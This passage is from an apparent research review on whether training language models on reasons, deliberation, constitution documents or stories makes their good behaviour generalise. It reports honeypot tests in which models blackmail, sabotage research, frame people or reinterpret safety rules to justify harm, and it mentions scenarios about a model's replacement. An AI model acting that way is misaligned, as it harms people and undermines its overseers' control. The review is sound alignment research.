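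Reasons had a clearer advantage against one kind of failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with subrules.

### Deliberation in the demonstrations

Demonstrations can contain reasons too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 with three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before further training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

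Kutasov and colleagues generated many scenarios similar to the test and kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not take the opportunity. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. These responses discussed ethics and values more often. Training on the responses from the best instruction lowered the rate to about 3%.

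A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, gives the same figures but describes the better responses as rewritten to include deliberation. The number of examples does not explain the difference, because the results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut the datasets to 8,000 responses each. But the extra instruction may have changed more than the deliberation, since an assistant told to argue openly against unjust rules and leave the final decision to people may also act differently after declining to misbehave.

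In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1%, matching a honeypot dataset 28 times the size. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. The larger honeypot set also contained deliberation, so stating reasons was not enough to make good behaviour carry over equally well to new situations.

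Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without this step, the model trained on the advice misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as before training. But the unrevised answers also came from a prompt that asked for responses in line with the constitution, and they probably contained reasons of some kind, so the quality of the answers seems to have mattered more than whether they included a reason.

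The deliberation may also help at test time, as an input to the action. In one transcript, the model trained on advice listed its options and its objections to blackmail before acting. Requiring it to act immediately, as Liu and colleagues did with their agents, would show how much of the improvement comes from the trained weights alone.

Kutasov and colleagues also used documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, so the amount of text mattered. Many of the stories describe how a character reasons and copes with difficulty, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

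### Reasons or merely relevant text

Language models wrote most of the text in these experiments from specs and principles, so it is only indirectly a human explanation. The text also differs from ordinary training data in subject, style and quality, as well as in giving reasons. Controls like the random and irrelevant rationales can help separate the effects of these differences.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, includes such a control. One model was trained on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs choose the right action, another on the same amount about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. All three were then trained further on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On questions similar to the documents, the first model scored highest and the second lowest, as expected. On most of the chat tests, the two models trained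 on the documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On tests with agents, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

One explanation OpenAI suggests is that documents about alignment make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave. But this experiment left out half of what Li and colleagues did. To isolate the documents' effect, OpenAI gave the models no safety training afterwards, so there were no demonstrations of good behaviour for the documents to influence. The documents also described fictional AIs, not the model's own intended behaviour.

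Comparing texts that call for different kinds of good behaviour gives clearer evidence that a text's content matters. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers revised to fit consequentialist, deontological or virtue-based principles. Each model took on the matching outlook, so the answers did more than make the model better behaved in general.

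In a small experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*) measured the effect of irrelevant text. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with boxed final answers, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other kinds of question.

| Sentence added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
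| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| A remark that the question comes from a larger set | 62.5% |

Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy could not explain why filler helped at all. The effective sentence states a policy without giving a reason for it. It also works partly as an input, because supplying it at test time made the model box its answers more often. Still, the rate was 97.4% when the training loss ignored the boxed answers, so the behaviour transferred without direct training on the boxes.

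They also trained one model on advice justified by animal welfare and another on the same recommendations justified by ordinary practical reasons. The first model's answers to new questions expressed more concern for animals. However, the score measured how much concern an answer expressed, so a model could raise it by discussing animals more while recommending the same thing.

### A few conflicting examples

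Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested midtraining independently using an invented task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter whose rules never mention cost. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two policies lead to the same choice of crew.

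When the policies conflicted, the first copy chose the charter's crew 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This reproduces the cheese result in a much larger model. Both copies were given the same amount of text, so quantity cannot explain the difference.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite policy. The share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13% in the first copy, and the share that followed profit fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The two-feature classifier behaves the same way. In conversation, however, the first copy still gave accurate answers about the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

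They also varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. This is closer to a direct test of reliance, since the price changes while the charter's choice stays the same. After ambiguous examples alone, the copy that had read about the charter followed it at about the same rate whatever the price. After the 2% of conflicting examples, it followed the charter much less often as the price rose.

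Documents also had a limited effect on rules that the examples left out. In a separate experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with documents about them and 19% without. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents only described these two clauses and didn't show dispatchers applying them. Some of the gains may therefore come from demonstrations in the documents rather than from descriptions of the clauses.

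These experiments mostly used one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also built their documents around the charter's rules and the aim of applying them exactly, so the results are better evidence about documents in general than about documents that argue for a rule.

### Later training without conflict

Further training on unrelated, harmless examples can weaken the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this in a separate experiment with two Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released. At its worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations lost 88% of its improvement on the scenarios about replacement, while the model also trained on the documents lost 39%. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that midtraining makes the behaviour more durable.

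Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution kept their advantage through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Baines and colleagues rewarded a version of Gemma 4 on the ambiguous voyages. Reading about the charter had raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned from demonstrations, but raised it by only 8 points when the model learned from rewards without reasoning first.

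In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, midtraining improved Gemini 3 Flash on three of four safety tests. Early versions of the model could list the traits described in their training documents but did not reliably show them in conversation. Google DeepMind also warns that training can damage a model's ability to use tools, and that a model that can no longer send emails may appear to be refusing to send a harmful one.

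A model can state reasons and then, in the same response, make a choice that doesn't follow from them. When Baines and colleagues let their model reason before choosing a crew, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew.
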